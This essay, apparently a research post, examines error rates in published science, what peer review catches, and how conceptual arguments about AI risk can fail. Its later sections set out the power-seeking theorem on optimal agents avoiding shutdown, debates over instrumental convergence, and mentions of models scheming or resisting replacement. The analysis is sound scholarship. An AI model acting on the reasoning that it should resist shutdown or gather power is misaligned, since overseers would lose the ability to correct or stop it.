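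AI models have made such searches much easier. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon et al., 2025) used OpenAI's GPT-5 to check 2,500 machine-learning papers from two leading conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS, and the journal TMLR. The check covered only objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, invalid derivations and numbers that contradict each other. A second pass removed false alarms and marked the mistakes that looked substantive. The system flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper, and at least one in 99.2% of papers. The share of papers with at least one potentially substantive mistake was lowest at ICLR (23.8%), higher at NeurIPS (30.8%) and highest in TMLR (36.0%).

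Bianchi and colleagues then checked 316 of the flags themselves, all from papers in which the system had reported at least one substantive mistake. They confirmed 263 as real, or 83%, and judged 86 of those to be substantive. The false alarms mostly came from unusual notation and from errors in converting the papers to text, such as a lost square root sign. When the researchers planted 90 mistakes in five of their own papers, the system found only 60% of them.

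"Substantive" here is broad and covers any error that could seriously confuse a typical reader. In one paper, a mistake in probability theory invalidated three of the four main theoretical results. Another paper gave the size of a public dataset as 30 million pairs when it contains about 0.3 million, which is misleading but might not affect the paper's conclusions. The reviewers counted both errors as substantive. If the flags are representative, the share of machine-learning papers whose main conclusion fails must be lower than 24–36%, but nobody has measured how much lower.

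The output of an AI audit is close to useless as an error rate unless people check it. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) reports that three smaller models claimed to find "clear errors" in most of the articles they read. The number of claims depended much more on the model than on the journal. A spot check found that some claims were wrong and others concerned trivial errors, such as a missing decimal point.

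Larger models also flag things that aren't errors. In November 2026 a widely shared audit used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to identify 872 "major errors" in astrophysics. The audit screened about 50,000 papers only for problems like plagiarism and chatbot text, and the 872 errors came from 659 papers that it examined in more depth. Durrett (2026, *In defense of astrophysics*) showed some of the claims to Paul Torrey, an astrophysicist who knew the papers. The first on the list concerned a statement that simulations match observations. Torrey thought the statement was perhaps generous, but the paper had evidence for it, so it wasn't an error.

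Some machine learning papers also come with code that doesn't run or doesn't match the paper. *AI Looks Back Over 100 Years of Papers* (Cheng, 2026), an article for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, describes an American company's audit of papers presented at ICML, another leading conference. AI agents tried to reproduce 92 papers with at least five checkable claims each, and in only 34 of those papers did they reproduce more than 40% of the claims. Cheng calls the other 58 papers impossible to reproduce, which is too strong, because some of the failures came from missing files or outdated software, and four papers relied on AI models that their developers had since withdrawn. But the agents also found real discrepancies. For example, one paper claimed to train only 0.77% of a model's parameters, but the released version had trained 6.31%.

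### Errors in pure reasoning

Of the fields with measured error rates, mathematics is the closest to conceptual argument, because a proof contains no data. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), Tim Gehrunger, a mathematician at ETH Zurich, describes a recent audit in which OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol extracted the main theorems from 656 papers on arXiv, a preprint server that does not referee papers, and searched for counterexamples. It reported major errors, which require reworking a central claim, in 5.95% of the papers and easily repaired errors in another 30.49%. In 27.9%, the counterexample contradicted the literal wording of a theorem, but the authors' intention was clear.

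The rate of major errors fell to 1.46% for papers posted in August and September 2026. Gehrunger suggests that authors had started checking their papers with AI before posting, though AI-written proofs may also contain errors that are harder for a model to find. The later sample has only 137 papers, two of them with major errors, so the size of the fall is uncertain.

A search for counterexamples can't detect a broken proof when the theorem is true, as with the unbalanced group theorem, because a true theorem has no counterexamples. The share of these papers with a seriously flawed argument is therefore probably higher than 6%, assuming that most of the reported counterexamples are correct.

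### Why the rates differ so much

The table lists the main figures and matches them to the three parts of an argument that Ord and colleagues distinguish: theory, model and calculation. It adds a count, from infoDOCKET's *One in 277 PubMed-Indexed Papers In 2026 Shows Fabricated References, Says Analysis* (2026), of biomedical papers that cite nonexistent sources.

| Event | Rate | Part of the argument at fault |
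|---|---|---|
| Retraction, biomedical papers (2007 analysis) | 0.006% of papers | Any part, or none if the cause is misconduct |
| Retraction, all fields, papers from 2021 | 0.12% of papers | Any part, or none if the cause is misconduct |
| Citation of a source that does not exist, early 2026 | 0.36% of papers | None directly |
| Central claim needs reworking, mathematics preprints | 6% of papers | Calculation, including derivation |
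| Flawed statistical result, *Nature* and *British Medical Journal* | 11% of results | Calculation |
| Same data and same analysis, result not even approximately the same | 26% of papers | Calculation, or missing information |
| Same data, different analyst, different conclusion | 26% of reanalyses | Model |
| Potentially substantive mistake, machine learning | 24–36% of papers | Mostly calculation, including derivation |
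| Failed replication, social science | 51% of papers (25–71% by criterion) | Model or calculation, or chance |
| Any flagged mistake, machine learning | 99% of papers | Mostly calculation, including derivation |

The highest rate is about 16,000 times the lowest, too large a gap to come from differences in quality between fields. A paper counts in the last row if it has one wrong number in a table. It counts in the first row only if it has a serious flaw, a reader notices the flaw, and an editor is willing to act. The rates also use different units. One paper can contain twenty statistical results, so if 11% of results are flawed, the share of papers with at least one flawed result could be much larger.

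No row in the table counts mistakes of theory separately. Repeating a study usually can't reveal them, because the repeat relies on the same background theory. Anyone who had checked Lord Kelvin's measurements and redone his arithmetic would have got roughly the same wrong age for the Earth, and his estimate would have counted as successfully replicated.

### What has a counterpart in a conceptual argument

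Error rates for slips in calculation apply directly to AI risk arguments, but these arguments contain little arithmetic. Error rates for invalid derivations apply too, and the 6% figure from mathematics is a reasonable starting point. It could easily be too low for conceptual arguments, because mathematicians define their terms exactly and a single counterexample can show that a theorem is false. The audit could distinguish a false theorem from a badly worded one only because the intended meaning was clear. Critics of the argument that capable AI systems will seek power may disagree about whether a particular system counts as seeking power, and then nobody can say for certain whether the claim is false or badly worded.

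AI audits are also weakest at finding omissions, the flaws that matter most for a risk decomposition. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors, and the systems together caught 93. In all seven cases that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information from a paper. An overlooked route to catastrophe is also an omission, and probably harder to spot because it was never in the argument.

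Conceptual arguments have nothing closely equivalent to a failed replication, because they contain no experiment to repeat. The 51% failure rate also comes partly from chance variation in samples of people and a habit of publishing mainly positive results, neither of which is a flaw in reasoning. The SCORE reanalyses are a better model for testing a risk argument. Several people could take the same question and evidence, break the question into parts in their own way, and compare their answers. Carlsmith's three-premise version was a small test of this kind, but Carlsmith wrote the other version too.

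The choice between these rates greatly affects a risk estimate. Retraction rates barely change a stated risk of 5%, but with the 6% rate from mathematics, the risk could be anywhere from 4.7% to 10.7%. Treating the failed replications as errors would widen that range to between about 2.5% and 53%. This would be a mistake for the reasons above, but a critic who looked up "the error rate of science" might well make it.

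Journals have editors and a formal procedure for retracting papers, while many AI risk arguments appear as reports, essays or blog posts that only their authors can take down. Authors do sometimes withdraw work without a journal. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 AI-generated mathematics manuscripts and withdrew three of them for errors in less than a day (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). That is a withdrawal rate of 0.4%, already more than three times the journal rate for 2021, although journals typically take about two years to retract a paper. The manuscripts had attracted a lot of attention, and readers could demonstrate errors of this kind. An essay that argues for a high risk from AI can stay online unchanged for decades after most of its readers have stopped believing it, without ever entering a retraction count.

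## What peer review removes, and how far AI risk arguments go without it

Most of the papers behind published error rates passed peer review, while many AI risk arguments never went through it. Those arguments should be wrong much more often than published science if referees stop most flawed papers, but skipping review makes little difference if referees stop only a few. Medical journals have tested their own referees since the 1990s, and the results give a rough idea of how much error review removes.

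### Planted errors

An editor can find out what referees miss by putting mistakes into a paper on purpose. Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) took a paper that a weekly medical journal had already accepted and, with the authors' permission, added eight weaknesses. They sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers and got 221 reports back. Reviewers mentioned two of the eight weaknesses on average, and individual totals ranged from none to five, according to the summary in the Peer Review Congress' *1997 Abstracts*. Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking reviewers to sign their reports changed the number found.

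*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports a larger trial, in which 607 reviewers for the *British Medical Journal* each received the same three papers. Each paper contained nine major and five minor errors of method. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or about 29–33%. Some received training during the trial, which helped only slightly. Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical research, reached a similar conclusion from ten studies of reviewer training.

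These figures are for individual errors, whereas an error rate is the share of papers that are flawed. A reviewer who misses six errors out of nine may still reject the paper because of the other three. A 1998 experiment by William Baxt and colleagues is more relevant here. They gave reviewers a fictitious manuscript with deliberate errors, and 68% of the reviewers did not realise that the results failed to support the conclusions, according to *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers*.

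AI reviewers now find more planted errors than these human reviewers did, although the errors and papers were different. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half from astrophysics and half from machine learning. The errors ranged from typos to citations that reversed the cited paper's conclusion. The best system in astrophysics caught 71% of the errors, and a different system did best in machine learning, catching 81%. Most systems raised false alarms less than 10% of the time. But two small models trained on conference reviews or built for auditing papers caught less than 3% of the errors, so the quality of AI review varies widely.

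The type of error also matters. In astrophysics, all but one system caught at most 27% of the citation errors. The other caught 47%, because it had to retrieve and read the cited papers. AI risk arguments often borrow premises from earlier essays, so a reviewer who reads only the argument could easily miss a mistake in a borrowed premise.

Results are worse for errors that affect a paper's main claims. *ProReviewer* (2026) describes a test on 115 papers, each with one planted error in a finding, result or conclusion. The best system mentioned the error in only 27% of its reviews. It was built on a small model, so a larger one might do better. Many of its failures involved inconsistent numbers or confusion about which of two things caused the other. In other cases the system recorded the error in its working notes but left it out of the review.

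### Preprints and their published versions

Researchers have also compared preprints, which authors post before peer review, with the versions that journals later published. *Tracking changes between preprint posting and journal publication during a pandemic* (Brierley, Nanni and colleagues, 2022) compared 184 such pairs from biology and medicine. The conclusions in the abstracts had major changes in 17.2% of the papers on COVID-19 and 7.2% of the others. A main conclusion contradicted the earlier version in only one pair. A study presented at the Peer Review Congress found that the main findings changed in 10% of the epidemiology preprints it examined. It could not establish who had asked for the changes, or whether they made the papers more accurate.

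Sterian, Samra and colleagues (2024), in *An evaluation of the preprints*, compared 60 preprints from the 2022 mpox outbreak with their published versions. Numerical results changed in 32 pairs, but in 22 of those the changes were minor and did not affect the main conclusions. Of the 25 pairs whose quality the team could formally score, most received the same low score before and after publication. In July 2026, Nature's *Think preprints are unreliable?* reported that researchers who analysed 70,000 studies consider preprints reliable, although other scientists urged caution.

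Small changes could mean that the preprints were already good or that the referees missed their faults. The mpox results fit the second explanation better, since most of the published papers still scored badly. In the Peer Review Congress abstracts, Gretchen Purcell and Frank Davidoff reported 206 substantive changes that review and editing had made to seven medical articles. About 46% of the changes supplied missing information, 30% cut excess detail, and only 7% corrected inaccuracies.

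These comparisons leave out papers that never reached a journal, and strict peer review would have most of its effect on those papers. Sixteen of the 76 mpox preprints were still unpublished about two years later. Sterian and colleagues could score seven of those and saw no clear difference in quality between them and the published ones. *Comparison of effect estimates between preprints and peer-reviewed journal articles*, which covers COVID-19 trials, also found that published and unpublished trials had similar characteristics, but could not determine whether referees had blocked any for unsupported conclusions. Some preprints may have stayed unpublished because their authors gave up or moved on.

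### From a published error rate to an unreviewed one

Suppose that reviewers stop a share *d* of the flawed papers and pass all the sound ones. The number of sound papers stays the same, while the number of flawed papers is multiplied by 1 − *d*. The odds of error, meaning the number of flawed papers for each sound one, are therefore multiplied by 1 − *d* too. Working backwards gives

odds before review = odds after review / (1 − d)

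If 10% of published papers are flawed, there is one flawed paper for every nine sound ones, so the odds of a flaw after review are 1/9, or about 0.11. If *d* is 30%, the odds before review were 0.11 / 0.7, or about 0.16, which is an error rate of about 14%. The table gives results for other values.

| Share of flawed papers stopped (*d*) | Error rate before review, if 10% of published papers are flawed |
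|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 30% | 14% |
| 54% | 19% |
| 69% | 26% |
| 90% | 53% |

The 54% and 69% rows are based on Baxt's experiment. If each reviewer independently has a 32% chance of noticing that a conclusion lacks support, an editor who rejects a paper whenever any reviewer notices would stop 54% of flawed papers with two reviewers and 69% with three. None of the experiments with human reviewers suggests that review stops close to 90% of flawed papers. An error rate of 10% in published papers therefore suggests a rate of perhaps 14–26% before review.

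That difference has only a modest effect on a stated risk of 5%. If the risk is 1% when the argument is flawed, an error rate of 14% lowers the estimate to 4.4%, and an error rate of 26% lowers it to 4.0%. If the risk is 20% when the argument is flawed, the same error rates raise it to 7.1% and 8.9%.

The correction also depends on where the original rate came from. The 6% rate from mathematics already describes preprints, so anyone who starts from it shouldn't raise it for lack of review, although some of those papers had probably also been reviewed by a journal.

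Several of the formula's assumptions are doubtful, including the assumption that reviewers are independent. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) found that the claims in different reviews of the same paper at the ICLR conference overlapped by only about 10% from 2020 to 2022. Reviewers there evidently noticed different things, so a second reviewer added a lot. But the figure covers only points that somebody raised, so it doesn't show how often every reviewer missed the same flaw.

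Reviewers also stop sound papers, which weakens the filter. If they stop a share *d* of flawed papers and a share *s* of sound ones, the odds that a paper is flawed before review equal the odds after review multiplied by (1 − *s*) / (1 − *d*). Consider a journal that stops 90% of flawed papers and 80% of sound ones. It rejects about 82% of what it receives, so it looks strict, yet a published error rate of 10% would imply an error rate of only 18% before review, compared with 53% if it stopped no sound papers. If it stopped equal shares of both, review would not change the error rate.

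There is good evidence that reviewers select for things other than soundness. In the experiment by Godlee and colleagues, reviewers who knew the authors' identities had about twice the odds of recommending rejection, although they found no more weaknesses. Ann Link's study of the journal *Gastroenterology*, also in the Peer Review Congress abstracts, found that American reviewers recommended rejecting 35% of papers from the United States, while reviewers from elsewhere recommended rejecting 44%. A journal may also turn down a sound paper because the topic is unfashionable or the result is dull.

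Authors also often repair a flawed paper, so it is published instead of rejected. If they successfully repair every flaw that reviewers catch, the published error rate is the original rate multiplied by 1 − *d*. A published rate of 10% would then imply a rate before review of about 14% if *d* is 30%, and 100% if *d* is 90%.

Finally, the formula describes papers submitted to a journal. People who write for a forum may take less care because they don't expect referees, but they may also write more plainly and admit more doubt because they have no referees to impress. The experiments don't show which effect is larger.

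### The scrutiny AI risk arguments receive

Carlsmith's report did not go through a journal before its release in 2021, but Open Philanthropy later commissioned reviews of it and put them online. The reviewers included the philosopher David Thorstad, who thought the risk was tiny, and Nate Soares of MIRI, who thought a catastrophe was more likely than not. Commissioned review is a form of vetting, so it would be wrong to call the report unvetted.

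Unlike a journal's reviews, these could not stop the report from being published, because it was already public, so as a filter they had a *d* of zero. But anyone can read them and see which premises each reviewer attacked, which is seldom possible with a journal's reviews. Brierley and colleagues found published referee reports for only 3.4% of the COVID-19 papers in their sample and 12.4% of the others.

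Forums provide looser checking. Yudkowsky's objection to multiplying many stages appeared as an online essay, and readers of the computer model based on Carlsmith's decomposition publicly debated how much weight it deserved. This criticism can continue for years, whereas a journal's referees usually finish in months. But nobody assigns the checking, so hundreds of people may argue about an exciting premise while a dull one gets no attention. Many forum posts are in fact unvetted, because nobody reads them carefully.

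Criticism also shaped the argument before its release. Carlsmith writes that he tried to answer objections raised since the early work on the subject, and he cites two prominent sceptics, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the AI researcher Yann LeCun. Earlier versions of the argument often used the idea that an AI would maximise a mathematical function of its goals, and he avoids relying on it. He also includes an appendix on the problems of arguments with many steps.

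A growing number of AI risk arguments appear in journals and at conferences. For example, Alexander Turner and colleagues' theorem about power-seeking passed peer review at NeurIPS. Outside journals, the rules for conceptual work have become stricter. *Preprints Without Curation Are Increasingly Cited by Journals* (2026) reports that major machine learning venues have restricted position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting results, because their quality was falling. For instance, arXiv now requires computer science position papers to pass peer review elsewhere before they are posted.

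### A review of 81 peer-reviewed papers

Peer-reviewed AI risk papers are numerous enough to study as a group. For *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) searched two academic indexes, Scopus and Web of Science, in September 2024. They looked for English-language articles that mentioned AI together with terms such as "existential risk" or "human extinction", or that used phrases such as "rogue AI". The search returned 233 results, and 81 remained after they removed duplicates and off-topic papers. At least two of the three authors read each paper and recorded how it defined AI, how it handled time and probability, and which social and material conditions it discussed.

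The reviewers chose peer-reviewed work because they expected journals in these indexes to check arguments rigorously. They found a fragmented literature with "bold yet often unsubstantiated claims". Some papers assumed that AI would become conscious. Many gave events probabilities or dates that the reviewers consider impossible to calculate. Almost none discussed what AI development depends on, such as chips, money, data centres and politics.

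Bareis and colleagues work in technology assessment, a field that studies the social effects of new technologies and is often wary of dramatic forecasts. They call Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord "controversial academics", and they want regulators to pay more attention to present harms and the power of large technology companies. They also object to putting numbers on existential risk, which they think makes speculation look objective. That objection would apply to Carlsmith's report however good its reasoning was. Their complaint about consciousness would mostly not apply, because the report's premises concern what AI systems can do and plan.

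The review does not provide an error rate, because it does not report how many of the 81 papers made unsupported claims, and an unsupported claim may be incidental to a paper's conclusion. Its search terms would have missed technical papers that discuss misaligned AI without using words like "extinction", and the review covers nothing published since September 2024.

Even so, it undermines the assumption that peer review makes these arguments reliable. In one of its examples, Leonard Dung argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. In another, Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini suggest that a certain kind of AI agent, built on language models, could reduce the chance of catastrophe to about 0.05%. Referees passed both papers, though at least one of the conclusions must be badly wrong. A referee can reasonably recommend a paper for being original and well argued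 without believing its conclusion, especially in philosophy.

The review also contains minor errors that its referees missed. It credits the AI breakthrough in the board game Go to "Aleph Alpha", a German AI company, instead of Google DeepMind's AlphaGo. It dates the veto of a Californian AI safety bill to August 2024, a month too early. Neither error affects its conclusions.

### Reviewers who share assumptions

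In December 2023, Republican and Democratic leaders of the US House science committee wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that was planning to fund AI safety research. They complained that findings in the field were often self-referential and had not been improved by criticism from outside experts. Bareis and colleagues similarly point to a lack of work that draws on the social sciences and humanities.

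Shared assumptions limit what peer review can catch. Suppose half of all serious flaws lie in assumptions that everyone in a field accepts. If each reviewer has a 32% chance of noticing any other flaw, three independent reviewers will stop about 34% of flawed papers, compared with 69% if they were equally likely to notice every flaw. Adding more reviewers from the same field would not raise the figure above 50%. Peer-reviewed arguments in such a field would be only slightly more reliable than unreviewed ones.

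AI reviewers provide a small example of this effect. Litvak ran the same models over the same papers three times and found no additional errors. But when he pooled the results of models from three companies, they caught 20 more of the planted errors than the best single model.

The complaint that the field is self-referential was too broad even in 2023. Carlsmith's commissioned reviewers disagreed enormously about the size of the risk, so they can't have shared every important assumption. One of the 81 papers is a journal article by Thorstad that argues against the idea that AI will rapidly improve itself. The complaint fits better where a small group of people write, fund, review and cite each other's work.

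Bringing in outsiders can also introduce bias. *Does peer review identify the best papers* cites a 1977 study by the psychologist Michael Mahoney as evidence of confirmatory bias, the tendency to favour work that agrees with one's own views. Mahoney's reviewers judged the same methods more harshly when the results contradicted their theories. A referee who thinks all talk of AI takeover is science fiction might notice a weak premise that insiders accept, but might also reject a sound argument because of its conclusion.

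## How conceptual arguments about AI can fail

A conceptual argument can go wrong even when every fact in it is correct. A word can change meaning between premises, or an author can prove a weak claim and then rely on a stronger one. An author can also leave out an alternative, or treat an idealised model as if it were a real system.

### Four kinds of failure

A conceptual argument can fail when a word changes meaning between premises, as "goal-directed" easily does. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, notes that the usual argument uses the word in two claims. The first is that companies will build goal-directed AI because it is useful, and the second is that goal-directed AI will want to control everything that affects its goals. The second claim fits an agent that always takes whichever action best serves one fixed goal. But a company mostly wants a machine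 that gets a job done, and that machine could be much less single-minded. Grace imagines a robot made of a huge number of fixed reflexes, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway. It could tidy a house reliably without ever looking for a new way to do it, let alone seizing resources. A reader can check for this failure by replacing the word with its definition wherever it appears. If no single definition makes every premise believable, the argument has a problem.

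Arguments about AI risk can fail by treating the orthogonality thesis as a stronger claim than it is. The thesis, which Bostrom introduced in 2012, holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* points out that this is a claim about what is possible. The thesis doesn't show that dangerous goals are likely, and developers might usually produce safe ones because nearly all of them want to. The essay reports an informal poll in which 14 of 16 people took the thesis to mean that intelligence and goals have almost no relationship. In a differently worded poll, 10 of 13 chose options about possibility, so it is unclear how common the mistake is.

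An argument can also fail by using evidence about large errors to draw conclusions about small ones. Yudkowsky argued that human values are fragile, because an AI that had all of them except boredom might repeat one perfect moment forever. Grace replies that this shows the danger of leaving out a whole value, not of getting one slightly wrong. A face without a nose looks badly wrong, but AI systems trained on photographs hardly ever leave out the nose. Grace accepts that this reply fails if training produces an AI that only pretends to share its developers' aims, which researchers call scheming. In both examples, a reader can write down the weakest claim that the evidence supports and check whether the next step still follows from it.

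Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, whose four protections against AI catastrophe Grossi examined, have accepted that their list missed an alternative. The philosopher Leonard Dung pointed out that many superhuman AI systems might exist at once, and that those with good goals might restrain the others. The three philosophers agreed to add this as a fifth way to survive, and said that their estimate of the risk is therefore an upper bound. They doubt that it is much too high, arguing that someone who lists the obvious reasons why a friend might skip a party has probably listed the real one. The comparison is too generous, because people have experience with parties and none with superhuman AI. The estimate also isn't strictly an upper bound, since the overlaps that Grossi found between the protections would raise it. A reader can look for a missing alternative by imagining that the conclusion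 turned out to be false even though nothing on the list happened, and then trying to explain how.

The most common idealised model in this field is the utility maximiser, an agent that gives every outcome a score and always picks the action with the highest expected score. No physical system can do all the necessary computation, so Grace calls even humans "pseudo-agents, at best". Idealised models can still work well, as Newtonian mechanics does, but an argument goes wrong when it relies on an assumption that is false of the real system. A reader can check for this by listing the model's assumptions and asking whether the conclusion still holds without the false ones.

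Another test is to apply the argument to something familiar. Grace applies it to corporations, which pursue goals that differ from humanity's, can do far more than any individual, and benefit from power. The argument seems to imply that corporations will destroy the world, but few people expect that. A defender could answer that corporations consist of people, or that they are less intelligent and less consistent than a future AI would be. That may be right, but the argument then needs a premise about those differences.

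### From useful power to catastrophic power

Thorstad, one of Carlsmith's commissioned reviewers, has written a detailed criticism of the idea that advanced AI will seek power. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examines instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with many different goals would find the same means useful, such as power and self-preservation. He separates three claims that are easy to run together:

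1. **Goal Realization:** Some things, such as power, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
2. **Goal Pursuit:** A wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things.
3. **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** They would probably pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Bostrom's well-known statement of the thesis uses the word "implying" to move from the first claim to the second. Thorstad objects that agents have more than one goal. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The third claim is much stronger than the second. Most people want a salary, but few rob banks, and almost nobody tries to gain permanent control over humanity.

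One way to bridge the gap is to argue that developers will build misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals they didn't intend. Thorstad agrees that mild misalignment is likely. An AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but not dangerous. The third claim requires an AI that gives far too little weight to the disempowerment of humanity, or cares about something else enough to outweigh it.

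Researchers have documented much milder failures in simple systems. One agent, rewarded for seeing few dry tomatoes, learned to put a bucket over its head. Another, which had learned to open chests with keys, started collecting keys and ignoring the chests. Thorstad expects language models to do better because they understand what people mean. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give every living human a tumour to speed up cancer research, it refused. This is weak evidence, because an answer to a hypothetical question doesn't show what a system would do given the chance. Cappelen and colleagues also cite experiments in which leading models schemed.

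### What the power-seeking theorem proves

A mathematical proof could make the case for instrumental convergence without relying on examples like these. The best-known one is in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; peer-reviewed version 2021). The agent in the proof moves between a limited number of states and receives a reward in each. The list of rewards, called a reward function, represents the agent's goal. An optimal policy chooses moves that collect as much reward as possible.

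They define a state's power as roughly how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible goals. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has been shut down is stuck in one state, so it gets 1/2 per step on average. An agent that can settle in either of two states will choose the better one, and the larger of two such numbers is 2/3 on average, so this agent has more power.

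In one example, the agent can shut down, enter a left room with one state where it can stay, or enter a right room with two. Counting shutdown, there are four states where it can stay. If it cares only about its average reward in the long run, it will usually head for the one with the highest reward. Across all the ways of shuffling any set of rewards among the states, shutdown gets the best of the four rewards about a quarter of the time, so avoiding shutdown is optimal in about three-quarters of the shuffles.

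The theorem generalises this idea. Suppose one move leads to a region whose options include a copy, with the states relabelled, of everything available after another move. If the agent can't reach either region any other way, the first move is optimal for at least as many shuffles as the second. In the small example, the 2021 result guarantees that avoiding shutdown is optimal for at least half the shuffles. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raises that minimum to three-quarters. The paper also suggests that in the video game Pac-Man, perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it optimal to die immediately.

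Turner and colleagues' results are about optimal policies, which training an AI system doesn't generally produce. They wrote that they expected later work to extend the theory to the policies that real systems learn. They also conjectured, but didn't prove, that optimal agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of other agents. Turner has since disavowed using the theorem as an argument about real AI.

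### Thorstad's three objections

Thorstad accepts the mathematics but argues that the theorem supports the wrong premise. The theorem suggests that an AI would resist being switched off. That would make an AI harder to stop if it were already trying to disempower humanity, but it gives no reason to think that an AI would try. Power in the theorem also just means being well placed to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, so even an AI that wanted to save the whales would seek it.

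His second objection replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, which Thorstad calls Dreamland, where the agent can only do things like count sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland has 97 states and there are three resting places outside it, the best reward falls inside Dreamland in about 97% of shuffles. The theorem now implies that most agents would choose to go there. If they would, developers could make AI safe by offering it a Dreamland. But if a sensible agent would instead see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same, counting states is a poor way to predict what agents will do.

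This objection works against the counting argument but not against a simpler one. An AI whose goal is to produce paperclips can't produce any while it is shut down or counting sheep. That reasoning doesn't depend on how many states there are, but it doesn't show how far the AI would go to stay switched on.

Thorstad's last objection is that shuffling an agent's rewards provides little evidence about which rewards it is likely to have. He would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping those two values would make him a robber, and including blackmail and murder in the shuffle would create many more criminal versions of him. But his upbringing was never likely to produce those versions, however many there are. Training also makes some goals more likely than others, so the share of possible goals that are dangerous is different from the chance that training will produce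 a dangerous one. This is the most damaging of the three objections because it would apply even if the theorem covered every real environment.

### Replies from defenders

The most careful defence so far is a different proof in Tarsney (2025), *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, which responds to an earlier version of Thorstad's paper and to related work by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow. Tarsney measures an agent's power by which outcomes it can bring about and with what probabilities. If one position offers everything that another does and more, an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely to choose the first. If the first position is better for any goal at all, the agent is almost certain to choose it and would accept some risk to get there. Unlike the 2021 theorem, this result doesn't assume that the agent collects a reward at each step. It also helps explain why survival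 and free information would be useful to almost any agent.

Tarsney also proves that no measure of power can predict every choice without some knowledge of the agent's goals. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes and an agent must choose between two positions. The first lets it rule out any one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 25% and leaves the other nine equally likely. An agent that dislikes only one outcome would choose the first position, because it could avoid that outcome for certain. An agent that wants only one outcome would choose the second, because it would have a 25% chance of getting that outcome instead of 11%.

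The prediction is much stronger when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Nearly every utility maximiser would find that tempting unless it was already doing very well or would have to give up a great deal in the attempt. In a world with many powerful rivals, Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may be of little use in predicting what AI will do. This defence supports Thorstad's first claim and part of the second. The third would depend on questions Tarsney doesn't claim to have settled: how much power is within an AI's reach, what it would have to give up to get it, and what goals developers actually give their systems.

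Cappelen and colleagues also accept that an AI could want power without wanting it enough to destroy humanity for it, just as countries seek power without wiping out all their rivals. But countries deter one another because their strength is comparable, and people might be unable to deter a vastly more powerful AI. AIs might also have a stronger motive if people kept replacing them with newer models and frustrating their goals. These replies make the third claim more plausible, though they rely on assumptions about the future that aren't part of the theorem.

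Carlsmith's argument also requires something weaker than Thorstad's third claim, which is about what a wide range of agents would probably do. Carlsmith's fourth premise requires only that some of the systems people deploy seek power and cause great damage. If Thorstad persuades a reader to lower the probability of this premise from 65% to 10%, and the other numbers stay the same, Carlsmith's estimate falls from 5.1% to 0.8%, which is still a serious risk of losing control of the future. Thorstad has found a real gap in any argument that moves directly from the theorem to a probable catastrophe. Whether that gap is an error in a particular AI risk argument depends on how large a risk its author claimed.

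### A disputed charge of equivocation

Critics and defenders sometimes disagree about whether an argument contains an error. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) reduce the standard argument to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They argue that the first premise is about general intelligence, like that of humans but greater, while the second is about instrumental intelligence, or skill at achieving a given goal. If so, the argument is invalid because "intelligence" means different things in the two premises.

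Müller and Cannon then test whether one meaning of "intelligence" could work in both premises. If it means general intelligence, the second premise becomes doubtful, because people with general intelligence can reflect on their goals and change them for ethical reasons, and a superintelligent AI could presumably do so too. If it means instrumental intelligence, the first premise becomes doubtful. A program that plays the board game Go better than any human is no threat, because it considers nothing beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to realise things like "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off". Müller and Cannon ask why an AI that could realise this could not also realise that some things matter more than winning at Go.

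Häggström answers in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. It helps the AI win to work out that it can't win while turned off, but not to decide that other things matter more. He also finds the criticism ambiguous. Müller and Cannon ask which thoughts are "accessible" to the AI, which could mean thoughts it can consider or thoughts it would accept as true. A very intelligent AI could consider the idea that the moon is made of green cheese, but its intelligence would lead it to reject it. Similarly, an AI that values only winning at Go could consider whether killing everyone has negative utility and conclude that it doesn't, because "utility" for this AI means games won.

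Häggström has the better case on whether the word has to change its meaning, but his reply is less successful at showing that the second premise is true. He admits that part of his reasoning is circular, because it assumes that an AI can have a stable final goal, which would be false if intelligent agents were bound to discover and follow objective moral truths. The dispute therefore depends on a much older one about whether more rational beings would understand morality better and be more motivated to follow it, as Kant thought and Hume denied.

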